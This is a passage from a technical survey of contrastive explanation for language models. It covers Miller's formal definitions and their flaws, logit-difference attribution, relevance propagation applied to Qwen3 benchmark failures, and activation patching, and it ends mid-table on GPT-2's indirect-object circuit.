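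The theorem holds only if "consistent" excludes sets of changes that undo each other, as well as sets that cannot occur together. Suppose a staircase light is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions. Both switches are down, and we ask why the light is off rather than on. The pair ⟨down, up⟩ meets all five clauses for the upstairs switch, and also for the downstairs one. Both switches can be up at once, but moving both leaves the light off. This restriction matters for networks because they contain many variables whose effects depend on one another.

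### How close the definition is to Lipton's

Miller presents CAC4 as Lipton's condition in symbols, but CAC3, like Lewis's rule, concerns an imagined situation in which the foil happens. The definition therefore allows the answer that Lipton rejected in the case of the two invitations. If Lewis would have gone to Oxford had Monash not invited him, the pair ⟨Monash invites him, Monash does not⟩ meets all five clauses.

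Miller's condition identifies what to change to get the foil, whereas Lipton's identifies where the two possibilities diverged. An experimenter who intervenes on a network will usually find Miller's easier to test.

A literal version of Lipton's condition is also hard to write down. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) tries in description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts and rules about categories. It compares the statements from which the fact follows with the missing statements that the foil would have needed to follow, and judges the result unpromising, probably because the first statements are all present and the second all absent, so the two lists share nothing that could cancel out. The paper's own definition instead compares a justification of the fact with a justification of the foil. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) similarly computes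 causes of both P and Q and compares them.

### One situation or two, one model or two

A *congruent question* concerns two situations that both occurred, as in "why 'bee' for this picture but 'fly' for that one?" The outcome in the second situation, here 'fly', is called the surrogate and takes the place of the foil. In the simple case, the same model M runs in two contexts, u and u′. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive congruent cause if X = x is a partial cause of the fact in (M, u), X = y is a partial cause of the surrogate in (M, u′), X = x and X = y have no event in common, and X is maximal. The second context already supplies the values that go with the surrogate, so there is no need to imagine a situation. For a picture of a bee and a picture of a fly, the answer is again the stinger and the wings.

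Theorem 2 is the counterpart of Theorem 1 and works in both directions. If we take all the values that differ between the two runs and put those from the fly picture into the run on the bee picture, the program outputs "fly". The reverse swap makes it output "bee". Activation patching is an experiment of this kind, but it usually moves one component's value at a time.

In the 2021 version, Miller renames alternative questions "counterfactual" and congruent questions "bi-factual". Both versions match these questions to the four kinds that Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish.

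| Van Bouwel and Weber | Example | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact: why does *a* have property P? | Why did the model output "Austin"? | Neither kind |
| P-contrast: why does *a* have P rather than Q? | Why "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" for the Dallas prompt? | Alternative |
| O-contrast: why does *a* have P while *b* has Q? | Why "Austin" for the Dallas prompt but "Sacramento" for the Oakland prompt? | Congruent |
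| T-contrast: why does *a* have P now but had Q before? | Why "Austin" today but "Texas" before the last update? | Congruent |

People ask congruent questions about AI. Miller cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2019) of clinicians who used an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care. Some of them wanted to see past patients who had presented similarly but had not necessarily received the same diagnosis.

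The last row of the table needs the general case, in which both the models and the contexts may differ. Each half of the answer can then contain equations as well as values. Miller again requires that the halves share nothing. They may cite different variables only where one model has a variable that the other lacks. Suppose the program returns "unknown" for a bee with five legs, while a newer version, which also reads a label attached to the picture, returns "bee". The contrastive cause pairs the old classifying equation with the new equation plus the label.

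Suppose an early version of the toy model stopped at the state and answered "Texas" to the Dallas prompt, and an update made it answer "Austin". The city, relation and state are the same in both runs, so the only difference is in the output equation, which copies the state in the early version and looks up its capital in the later one. But further training of a real language model usually changes a great many of its parameters slightly, so almost every layer computes a slightly different function, and the definition gives no way to tell which of these differences are important.

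Miller also allows congruent questions about two situations with the *same* outcome, for someone who expected them to differ. The definition works less well here. If we ask why the toy model answers "Austin" for both Dallas and El Paso, the definition gives ⟨Dallas, El Paso⟩, but that is the difference that puzzled the questioner. A good answer is that both cities are in Texas, but the difference condition excludes this fact because the two runs share it.

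### The toy chain, clause by clause

Suppose for now that the toy model has two cities, Dallas and Oakland, and three relations, "capital", "largest city" and "name". The relation "name" stands for prompts such as "The name of the state containing Dallas is". Why did the model answer "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" on the original prompt?

| Clause | ⟨Dallas, Oakland⟩ | ⟨Texas, California⟩ |
|---|---|---|
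| CAC1 | If we change Dallas to Oakland, the output is no longer "Austin" | If we change Texas to California, the output is no longer "Austin" |
| CAC2 | The output is not "Sacramento" | The output is not "Sacramento" |
| CAC3 | After we set the city to Oakland, the output is "Sacramento", and it depends on Oakland | After we set the state to California, the output is "Sacramento", and it depends on California |
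| CAC4 | Dallas is not Oakland | Texas is not California |
| CAC5 | No larger set qualifies | No larger set qualifies |

CAC5 holds because changing any one of these variables alone changes the output. Every actual cause here is therefore a single variable by AC3, so CAC1 rules out any pair that combines two of them.

The relation is also a cause of "Austin", but it fails CAC4 because Sacramento is a capital too. Miller's Theorem 4 leads to the same result in a different way. Under this theorem, if we assume exactly one of the fact and the foil must happen, the ordinary actual causes of the fact are the contrastive ones. Once the output has to be either "Austin" or "Sacramento", the relation cannot vary. This is close to Hitchcock's proposal.

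So the city and the state both count as causes under the definition, which gives no reason to prefer either. This is true of chains in general, and it becomes more noticeable as they get longer. In a transformer, the full set of numbers after any one layer, across all positions in the text, determines everything that follows. If we treat each of these sets as one variable and replace any one of them with its counterpart from the Oakland run, the output changes to "Sacramento". A model with 32 layers therefore has at least 32 correct pairs for a single question. The definition separates causes that make a difference to this contrast from causes that do not, but whoever gives the explanation still has to choose a link in the chain, as people do when they explain a car crash.

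"Texas" is also a natural foil, because some models give it as the answer by mistake. For the output to be "Texas", the relation would have to be "name" while the state stayed the same. The state and city therefore fail CAC4, and the answer is ⟨capital, name⟩, meaning that the model output "Austin" because the relation was "capital" rather than "name". If the relation could only be "capital" or "largest city", "Texas" would be an impossible output and the question would have no contrastive answer.

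We can also take the middle step of the chain as the fact and ask why the state was Texas rather than California. The relation now fails at the first clause because it has no influence on the state. The city is the only part of the prompt that remains, so the pair is ⟨Dallas, Oakland⟩.

Strictly speaking, the clauses also admit the fact and foil themselves as a pair in each case, because overwriting "Austin" with "Sacramento" at the output changes the output. AC1 to AC3 don't prevent an event from causing itself, so we have to exclude such pairs ourselves, as Miller's examples do implicitly.

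A worse problem appears when we add El Paso to the list of cities and ask again why the model output "Austin" rather than "Texas". The pair ⟨Dallas, El Paso⟩ now qualifies. Dallas is a cause of "Austin". CAC3 lets us intervene on any number of variables, so we can set the city to El Paso *and* the relation to "name". The output is then "Texas", and El Paso is one of its causes, since a city in California would have given a different output. But changing Dallas to El Paso does nothing to produce "Texas". Miller's example of the bee and the fly doesn't show this problem because only one combination of features leads to each named creature, whereas many prompts can lead a language model to the same word.

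Miller informally summarizes the definition as the minimum number of changes that would make the foil true, but the five clauses do not require a minimum. Such a requirement would exclude El Paso, because changing the relation is enough. Geibinger and colleagues show that their framework captures a version of earlier contrastive explanations with as few elements as possible. Counting changes would still not help us choose between city and state in the Sacramento question, because each needs only one change.

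### What the questioner already knows

For Miller, a cause becomes an explanation only if it tells the questioner something new. The definition represents what someone knows by the set K of contexts that they consider possible. Anything true in every context in K is something they already believe. A contrastive pair is an explanation relative to K if four conditions hold:

- The questioner accepts that the fact happened and the foil did not.
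- The pair is a contrastive cause in every context in K where X = x is true. The causes may be of a looser kind here, which have to meet AC1 and AC2 but not AC3.
- The pair is minimal in this respect.
- The questioner is unsure whether X = x is true, and also unsure about X = y in the situation that goes with the foil.

If the program labels a seven-legged spider "unknown" rather than "spider", the explanation for someone who has not counted the legs is ⟨seven legs, eight legs⟩.

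Under Miller's definition, there is sometimes nothing left to explain. Miller describes a planning program that chooses actions to reach a goal. One action would achieve the goal but has an unmet precondition, so the program first chooses another action that will meet it. Someone who knows the goal, the chosen action and the program's equations asks why the program did not start with the action that achieves the goal. They can work out for themselves that its precondition was unmet, so the definition offers no explanation. If they did not know that the action had this precondition, the explanation would be part of the program's equations.

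Miller covers this second case with a *general* explanation, in which K contains different possible models as well as different contexts. The explanation then includes a formula from which the questioner learns how the model works.

This does help us choose among the links of the toy chain. Someone who typed the prompt already knows that it says Dallas, so they learn nothing from the city pair. If they also know the equations, they can infer the state, and there is nothing left to explain to them. Most people who use a language model know the prompt but not the mechanism, so a good answer for them describes the mechanism, for example that the model first identifies the state and then looks up its capital.

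Researchers who have the prompt and all of the network's parameters can compute every activation. Miller's definition treats whatever they could infer as something they already know, so nothing would count as an explanation for them, even though they may have no idea why the model said "Austin". Borner raises a similar objection to a later definition by Halpern, which also assumes that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. A definition suited to interpretability research would have to distinguish between having the parameters and understanding them.

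### A fire explained by a match that nobody dropped

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, found a more basic flaw in the move from causes to explanations. In their example, adapted from Borner, lightning is enough to start a forest fire, and so is a dropped match if someone has spilled benzine:

fire = lightning or (match and benzine)

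The questioner asks why there was a forest fire rather than no fire. They are certain that lightning struck. They don't know whether anyone dropped a match, but they know that if someone did, there was benzine too. According to Miller's definition, one correct answer is ⟨match not dropped, match dropped⟩, which means that the forest burned because nobody dropped a match.

Miller's definition inherits this answer from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation. Under that definition, lightning alone does not explain the fire, because the questioner thinks the match and benzine may also have been there, and in that case removing the lightning would have changed nothing. "Lightning and no match" does explain it, because if there was no match, the fire depended on the lightning. The missing match only rules out a rival cause. But Miller allows a contrastive explanation to use part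 of an ordinary one, provided that part is not only something the questioner already knows. The questioner already knows about the lightning, so the missing match is left as the explanation.

McAreavey and Liu offer two repairs, each replacing the underlying definition of explanation. The first uses a later definition by Halpern, under which an explanation must contain part of an actual cause, and bringing the explanation about must be enough to produce the fact in every context the questioner considers possible. The second uses Borner's definition, under which an explanation may leave out part of a sufficient cause only if the questioner is already certain of that part. Borner also separates potential explanations, which the questioner cannot yet confirm, from actual ones, which the questioner knows to be true.

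| Definition | Answers to "why fire rather than no fire?" |
|---|---|
| Miller | ⟨no match, match⟩, ⟨match, no match⟩, ⟨no benzine, benzine⟩, ⟨benzine, no benzine⟩ |
| Repair with Halpern's later definition | ⟨match, no match⟩, ⟨lightning, no lightning⟩, ⟨fire, no fire⟩ |
| Repair with Borner's definition, potential | ⟨match, no match⟩, ⟨benzine, no benzine⟩ |
| Repair with Borner's definition, actual | ⟨lightning, no lightning⟩, ⟨fire, no fire⟩ |

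Both repairs remove the absurd answers and allow the lightning, the obvious cause, by letting an explanation cite something the questioner already knows. Under Halpern's later definition, such an explanation is trivial but still an explanation. Someone who had read the Dallas prompt could then be told "because it says Dallas", which seems right, since people often need a reminder of which known fact mattered. Both repairs still allow the fire as an explanation of itself.

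McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's definition and the two repairs share one structure. We take a partial explanation of the fact and a partial explanation that the foil would have had after some intervention, and keep as many variables as possible on which the two differ. Any definition of ordinary explanation can supply these partial explanations. A contrastive explanation is therefore only as good as the ordinary definition it uses, and McAreavey and Liu suspect that adding the contrast can make that definition's defects worse.

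The equivalence holds only if the questioner rules out any context in which the fact and the foil are both true. A language model's output always meets this condition, because each position in the text holds one token, but a step in the middle of the chain may not. The toy model's state is a single variable that is either Texas or California, whereas a network can represent both at once, for instance when the prompt mentions Dallas and Oakland. To ask "why Texas rather than California?" about such a network, we first have to rephrase the question so that the fact and the foil are incompatible. For example, we can ask why the "Texas" feature was more active than the "California" one.

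## Why did the model output this word rather than that one?

Contrastive questions are easiest to ask about the model's output, because a single forward pass computes the logits of the fact and of every possible foil. The difference between the fact's logit and a foil's logit expresses the contrast because of how the model computes them.

Let *h* be the final state, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. The matrix that converts it into logits contains an output vector *w*ₜ of the same length for each token *t*. The token's logit is the dot product of *h* and *w*ₜ, meaning that we multiply them number by number and add up the results. Therefore

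logit(fact) − logit(foil) = *h* · *w*(fact) − *h* · *w*(foil) = *h* · (*w*(fact) − *w*(foil))

The difference between the two output vectors defines a direction, and the logit difference depends only on how far the final state *h* extends along it. Any part of *h* perpendicular to this direction, however large, adds the same amount to both logits and so doesn't affect the difference.

Suppose we could trace each part of the final state back to the words in "Can you stop the dog from". The invented numbers below show how much each part might add to the logits of three possible next words.

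| Source | barking | crying | walking | barking − crying | barking − walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| "stop" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| everything else | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

"From" contributes half of the logit for "barking" but has no effect on either contrast. Both logit differences are 2, so "barking" is about 7.4 times as probable as each of the other two words, but for different reasons.

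The last two columns don't show whether a word raised the fact's score or lowered the foil's. If "dog" had added nothing to "barking" and subtracted 2.5 from "crying", the difference would be the same. To distinguish these cases, we need a third point of comparison. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the right answer's logit with the average change across all four options in a multiple-choice question, because some components help the right answer by lowering the wrong ones.

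Explaining the logit of "barking" alone, without a foil, can give misleading results. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) show this for GPT-2 in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. GPT-2's logits are typically around −100, an arbitrary offset that softmax removes. When they applied a standard attribution method to the raw logit, it mostly explained the offset, and words that supported the prediction appeared to oppose it. They checked the rankings by removing words from the prompt. Removing the words ranked most important should lower the prediction's probability faster than removing those ranked least important, but this happened for only 6% of sentences, compared with about 50% expected from a random ranking. The figure was 99% when they first subtracted the average logit of the whole vocabulary, which made the average token the foil.

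### Two early methods

Researchers applied this idea to classifiers before they applied it to text generation. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, studied RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained further to sort texts into classes. Each class has an output vector, as each token does in a language model. They took the difference *u* = *w*(fact) − *w*(foil) and projected the final state onto it:

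C(*h*) = (*u* *u*ᵀ / *u*ᵀ*u*) *h*

The result is a multiple of *u*, and everything that supported both classes equally is gone. They call the set of all multiples of *u* the contrastive space. To test whether a feature mattered, they masked words or erased a concept such as gender from the state, and measured the change in

p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil))

This fraction depends only on the logit difference, which the projection leaves unchanged. The measure therefore makes the explanation contrastive even without the projection.

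In one experiment, the model read short biographies and assigned each to one of 27 professions. Erasing gender changed the fraction by 0.804 for "paralegal" rather than "attorney", but by no more than 0.225 for any other pair of professions. In the training data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. Masking names and pronouns in the biographies of predicted paralegals shifted the fraction by 10.5 percentage points when the foil was "attorney", 1.2 when it was "accountant" and 0.02 when it was "composer". A model can rely on gender to distinguish one pair of professions and barely use it for another, which an explanation of "paralegal" alone would not show.

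Jacovi and colleagues tested their method on a case with a known answer. They trained models on texts in which an added first word distinguished one class from the others. The method should have picked out the added word when that class was the fact or the foil, and some other word when it was neither. It was right in 96% to 98% of cases. However, it handles only one foil at a time and analyzes only the last layer, so a concept that appears irrelevant there may still have mattered in earlier layers.

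Yin and Neubig extended three existing methods to language models, where the choice of foil matters more because there are far more possible outputs than in a classifier. In their formulas, *x*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the *i*th input token, *x*₋ᵢ is the input with that token set to zero, and q is the model's output for a word, such as its logit. Two of the methods use a gradient, which measures how quickly an output changes as one slightly changes the input:

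*g*(*x*ᵢ) = gradient of [q(fact | *x*) − q(foil | *x*)] with respect to *x*ᵢ

- Contrastive gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values in *g*(*x*ᵢ)
- Contrastive gradient × input: *g*(*x*ᵢ) · *x*ᵢ
- Contrastive erasure: [q(fact | *x*) − q(fact | *x*₋ᵢ)] − [q(foil | *x*) − q(foil | *x*₋ᵢ)]

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the choice is to a word but not which side the word favours. The other two scores can be positive or negative. Erasure is the most direct because it removes the word, but it needs another forward pass for every word in the input. If the contributions in the table above added up, erasing "dog" would lower "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5, for a score of 2.5.

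To test these methods, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a collection in which each pair differs minimally and only one sentence is grammatical. Grammar determines which earlier word should settle the choice. After "Many teenagers were helping", for example, the word "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". They ranked the input words by score and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the right one, so a method that always ranked it first would get 1. These are some of the results for GPT-2:

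| Sentence pair | Average distance to the evidence, in tokens | Random ranking | Gradient × input: without foil, with foil | Erasure: without foil, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many teenagers were helping themselves / herself | 2.9 | 0.741 | 0.497, 0.860 | 0.728, 0.951 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 3.9 | 0.494 | 0.369, 0.631 | 0.434, 0.502 |
| Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | 1.0 | 0.437 | 0.984, 0.507 | 0.628, 0.352 |

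On the first two types of pair, both methods did worse than chance without a foil and better than chance with one. On the third, adding a foil made both much worse. The evidence in those pairs is the word "this", immediately before the choice, and methods without a foil tend to pick the preceding word whatever the question. They may therefore have picked "this" because of its position, but that doesn't explain why erasure with a foil fell below chance. In GPT-Neo, a similar model, a foil improved erasure on the same pairs from 0.548 to 0.755. Across most methods, a foil helped more when the evidence was further from the choice.

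The test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to. If GPT-2 chose "themselves" because of "were", a faithful explanation would score badly. Later work has kept this assumption. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) reused the BLiMP pairs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used natural sentences and checked whether explanations of the logit difference between two verb forms pointed to the verb's subject. Yin and Neubig also found that contrastive explanations made people slightly better at predicting GPT-2's choices.

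They then asked whether GPT-2 uses similar evidence to rule out similar foils. For each of many common words, they took 500 sentences and explained why GPT-2 would choose that word rather than each of 10,000 foils. They grouped foils whose explanations highlighted the same parts of the sentences. When the fact was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". When it was "page", one group consisted of plural nouns. "Black" had one group of colours and another that included "Asian", "Italian" and "British". GPT-2's representations of the words don't group them this way, since the nearest neighbours of "she" include "he" and "they". The groups suggest that GPT-2 uses one kind of evidence to rule out many related alternatives, so an explanation with "she" as its foil probably applies to "her" as well. Some groups were less coherent, such as one for "five" that mixed "the",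 "to", "in" and "not".

### From test sentences to real failures

These tests used short texts and foils the researchers knew in advance. Tan and colleagues tried contrastive explanation on errors that small open models made on standard benchmarks, where prompts can be long and nobody has marked the word that should have come next. Their fact is a wrong token, and their foil is a token that would have turned the model back toward the correct answer. The models always output the token with the highest logit, so the choice was not random.

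They begin with the logit difference and divide it among the units of the network, layer by layer, back to the input. This technique, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, assigns each unit a share of the difference, its relevance, and splits that share among the units that fed into it according to what each contributed. As Arras and colleagues explain, the rule for a layer that only multiplies by weights and adds is essentially

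Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢ is the value of input unit *i*, wᵢⱼ is the weight from *i* to *j*, and zⱼ is the resulting value of unit *j*. Suppose a unit has the value 3 because one input contributed 4 and another −1. If the unit's relevance is 6, the two inputs receive relevances of 8 and −2, which still add up to 6. Attention needs further rules, and the variant Tan and colleagues chose does not preserve the total exactly. An input word with positive relevance pushed the model towards the wrong token, and one with negative relevance pushed it towards the foil.

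Applying the same procedure between pairs of layers gives an attribution graph, which records how relevance moved from one position and layer to another. Each node is the whole state at one position, whereas other researchers build finer graphs from features.

Someone first has to find the wrong token. Tan and colleagues defined it as the earliest token at which the output leaves a correct path. Four large language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported agreement rates, at least two models chose tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89% of cases, but chose exactly the same token in only 56% to 74%. A difference of three tokens can matter a great deal, because a different position has a different final state and different foils.

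They then looked for a foil among the model's ten most likely tokens at that position, then among those of a larger model from the same family, and finally searched by hand. If several candidates were suitable, they took the one ranked highest. Replacing the wrong token with the foil also had to lead to a correct continuation. Few failures yielded a usable pair.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Average input, in tokens | Failures with a usable pair |
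|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with apps and tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

On IFEval and GAIA2, the main obstacle was finding a suitable foil, and they found none for about two thirds of the failures. On EvalPlus, they more often failed to identify which token was wrong. Their breakdown of exclusions does not quite match the rates in the table, so the exact shares are uncertain. All their later results cover only the minority of failures that changing a single token could repair, and these may well be the failures best suited to this kind of explanation.

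### What the failures had in common

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the relevance of the input words alone revealed a pattern in most of the usable cases. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a word that mattered. For example, one prompt asked for a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where the foil was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma. It did not in Qwen3-0.6B, but it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

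In the second pattern, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant word. When asked for code that lists the even digits between *a* and *b*, Qwen3-0.6B started its range at *a*, which fails when *a* is the larger number. The foil was "(min", the start of an expression that picks the smaller number. The text "(a" in the function's first line pushed the model strongly towards the error, apparently because the model copied it. Some failures showed both patterns.

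Saying that a model gave "commas" too little weight adds only a little to saying that it disobeyed the instruction. It rules out the possibility that the model gave the instruction plenty of weight but something else outweighed it. The classification also depends on judgement. Two people who sorted the failures into these patterns at first agreed on only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83% of a set of EvalPlus cases.

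Tan and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on human labels. In 60 failures, they masked the input words with the highest relevance, one after another, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This always worked and took 1.7 words on average, compared with 3.7 for a simple gradient method, which failed in a few cases. The masked words were therefore causes of the error in the ordinary sense. But any change away from the wrong token counted as a success, even if the model did not switch to the foil, so the test supports answers to "why P?" more directly than answers to "why P rather than Q?"

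### "First" rather than "<<"

Sometimes the input words explain little about a model's choice of word, and its layers explain more. One prompt asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angular brackets, as in "<<American Tonic>>". It then said "First repeat the request above word for word" and asked for the answer after that. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word in the prompt, as if it were still copying. It should have started its answer with "<<". The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for "<<", which made "First" about 190 times as probable.

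The relevance of the input words doesn't explain such a large gap. "First" favoured the error, as one would expect, but "<<" and "brackets" favoured the foil by a substantial amount. The attribution graph shows how the two sides developed over the model's 28 layers:

- In the lower layers, the relevance of "First" and of "<<" grew at a similar rate.
- At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute size, more than that of "First", as it gathered support from earlier words such as "brackets such as".
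- "First" then made large contributions to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" did so only at layers 22 and 24.

So the model had detected the brackets. Midway through the network, the evidence for the foil was stronger than the evidence for the word the model chose, but less of it reached the position where the model chose its next word. This diagnosis is more specific than "the model ignored the instruction", and it suggests where to intervene. Tan and colleagues did not report overwriting the contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 to see whether the model would then output "<<", so this explanation of the error remains a hypothesis.

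In the 23 cases that needed a graph, words other than the last one and the start marker contributed the largest share of relevance in the middle layers, and the sharpest changes usually came between layers 20 and 26. But the cases did not fall into clear types.

### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models preferred the foil in most cases. In these cases, the relevance of the instruction clearly favoured the foil, which it had not done in the smallest model. In the remaining failures, relevance hardly changed with size. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models improve for genuine reasons rather than by exploiting accidental cues.

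The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. They selected cases that the smallest model got wrong, so almost any other competent model would do better on them. And because relevance scores add up to roughly the logit difference, the scores should favour the foil overall whenever the model does. The informative result is that relevance changed for the description of the task and the part of the answer already written, as well as for the instruction. In a mathematics problem that they present in detail, the average relevance across layers showed no steady trend with model size. It was 0.69 in the smallest model, −1.29 in the next, 0.17 in the 4-billion-parameter model and −0.04 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

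They also followed Olmo-3-7B-Think through its training, using cases that an early checkpoint got wrong. That checkpoint came from step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The average logit difference fell steadily at later checkpoints. Relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and again between 8,000 and 10,000, mainly in the task description and the answer so far. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers moved the logit difference further towards the foil, while the final reinforcement learning had little effect. Here too, the cases come from the weakest version, so some improvement was to be expected.

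### The mathematics that stayed unexplained

MATH had the highest share of usable pairs, but a large fraction of its failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one failure, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4" and had to add the next digit. It chose 0 (the fact) instead of 1 (the foil). The fact, the foil and the position of the error are clear, but the digit depends on a calculation inside the network. Because the method adds up relevance over the thousands of numbers in each state, it can show which positions the calculation drew on but not how the model multiplied. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors requires analyzing individual neurons.

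In another MATH failure, most of the relevance came from the marker at the start of the text, which is the same for every prompt, and very little came from the reasoning the model had written. The paper interprets this as a built-in bias towards the wrong token, which may be true but doesn't explain why the model has the bias.

### What makes a good foil token

A good foil matches the fact in whatever we don't want explained. If we ask why GPT-2 chose "barking" rather than "Tuesday", the word "from" becomes important again, since "Tuesday" doesn't end in "-ing". *Contrastive Projection* shows a related problem with pairs of prompts. When the model was reading "dull" in one prompt and "boring" in the other, the difference between its internal states mostly concerned the endings each word can take, such as "-ly" and "-ed", which obscured the difference the researcher wanted to study.

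The foil should also be an answer that the questioner had some reason to expect. Tan and colleagues took the highest-ranked suitable token, which helps because it favours near misses. Their recovery test ensures that choosing the foil would have avoided the error. Without it, we might explain why the model made one mistake rather than another.

If several tokens meet these conditions, the explanation shouldn't depend much on which one we pick. Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs of tokens for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the 10 input words that most favoured the error stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of tokens affects the details of an explanation more than the main causes it identifies, though 12 cases is a small sample.

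Sometimes the foil is a set of tokens. In one test that Chen and colleagues used, GPT-2 completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is possible and any lower number is wrong. They averaged the output vectors of the possible endings, did the same for the wrong ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction to explain. Averaging gives very unlikely years the same weight as likely ones, so the result may partly concern endings that GPT-2 would hardly ever choose.

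### When the alternative is a phrase or a plan

People usually want to know why a model gave one answer rather than another, but an answer can be many tokens long, and the first token where two answers differ may be irrelevant to the question. If a model says "The capital is Austin" and we expected "It's Sacramento", the logit difference between "The" and "It" is about the phrasing, not the city.

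We can compare longer texts by their total probability. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) does this for sentence pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". Its margin is

m = log-probability of the grammatical sentence − log-probability of the ungrammatical one

If only the last token differs, the terms for the earlier tokens cancel and the margin equals the logit difference. If the texts differ earlier, the model predicts the later tokens from different preceding text, so there are two series of final states and no single direction expresses the contrast. The margin also favours shorter texts, since every additional token lowers the probability, and it depends on the exact wording of the foil. "Sacramento" and "It's Sacramento" are the same answer but would give different margins.

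*DeltaTrace* (2026) can explain the probability of a whole response, including the written reasoning. It keeps the response fixed, masks part of the prompt, and divides the resulting change in probability among the masked tokens. Because it compares two prompts rather than two responses, it can show that a passage made the response more likely, but not whether the passage made a competing response even more likely.

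A plan is even harder to reduce to a single token. In Tan and colleagues' example for GAIA2, a model writes a file immediately when it should have found the right folder first. They told the language models that located errors to mark the first token that commits the model to the wrong action, such as the start of a tool's name, and to skip earlier text in which it only considers what to do. This makes the error easier to locate, but the model may have settled on its plan hundreds of tokens earlier. The contrast would then explain why the model wrote one tool's name rather than another's, and the explanation might just be that it was following its plan. Tan and colleagues propose contrasts between phrases or whole steps as future work.

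## Which internal components made the difference?

Relevance scores divide up a logit difference without changing anything in the network. They can suggest that a component mattered, but they can't test it. Activation patching tests it by overwriting the component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs on two prompts that differ in one respect:

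1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one stored in the first run.

If the answer in the third run moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carried something that made a difference. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then

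effect = (LD in the patched run − LD on the Colosseum prompt) / (LD on the Eiffel prompt − LD on the Colosseum prompt)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for "Paris". Suppose LD is 4 on the Eiffel prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and patching one attention head raises it from −4 to −2. Changing the prompt moved LD by 8 and the patch restored 2 of that, so the effect is 2/8, or 0.25. The 2 is the head's *indirect effect*, the part of the change in LD that passes through the head. Researchers repeat the third run for every component of interest. The effects need not add up to 1, because components influence one another. Patching from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel run instead may give a different result.

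### A foil and a surrogate in one experiment

Patching combines two kinds of question that Miller distinguishes. "Rome" is the foil for the Eiffel prompt, and the Colosseum run provides the surrogate, so the experiment addresses both "why 'Paris' rather than 'Rome' here?" and "why 'Paris' here but 'Rome' there?"

To answer the first question using Miller's definition, we need a value that would have gone with the foil. An attention head's output is a long list of numbers, and nobody could guess which list goes with "Rome". With the surrogate, the second run supplies one. Miller's clauses are either met or not, but patching measures the size of a head's effect. A head with an effect of 0.25 does not switch the answer on its own, but it may still be a partial cause if it would switch the answer once other components had changed.

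A surrogate does not always supply a foil. Some researchers add random noise to the representation of "Eiffel Tower" instead of naming another building. Noise doesn't supply a second answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to take "Rome" from the Colosseum prompt to compute a logit difference.

### Why "Mary" rather than "John"?

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain this choice completely. On sentences of this type, the logit of the right name is on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, and it is higher 99.3% of the time. Finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left would be enough to get the right answer.

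The explanation is a *circuit*, a part of the network that performs most of the computation for a task. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
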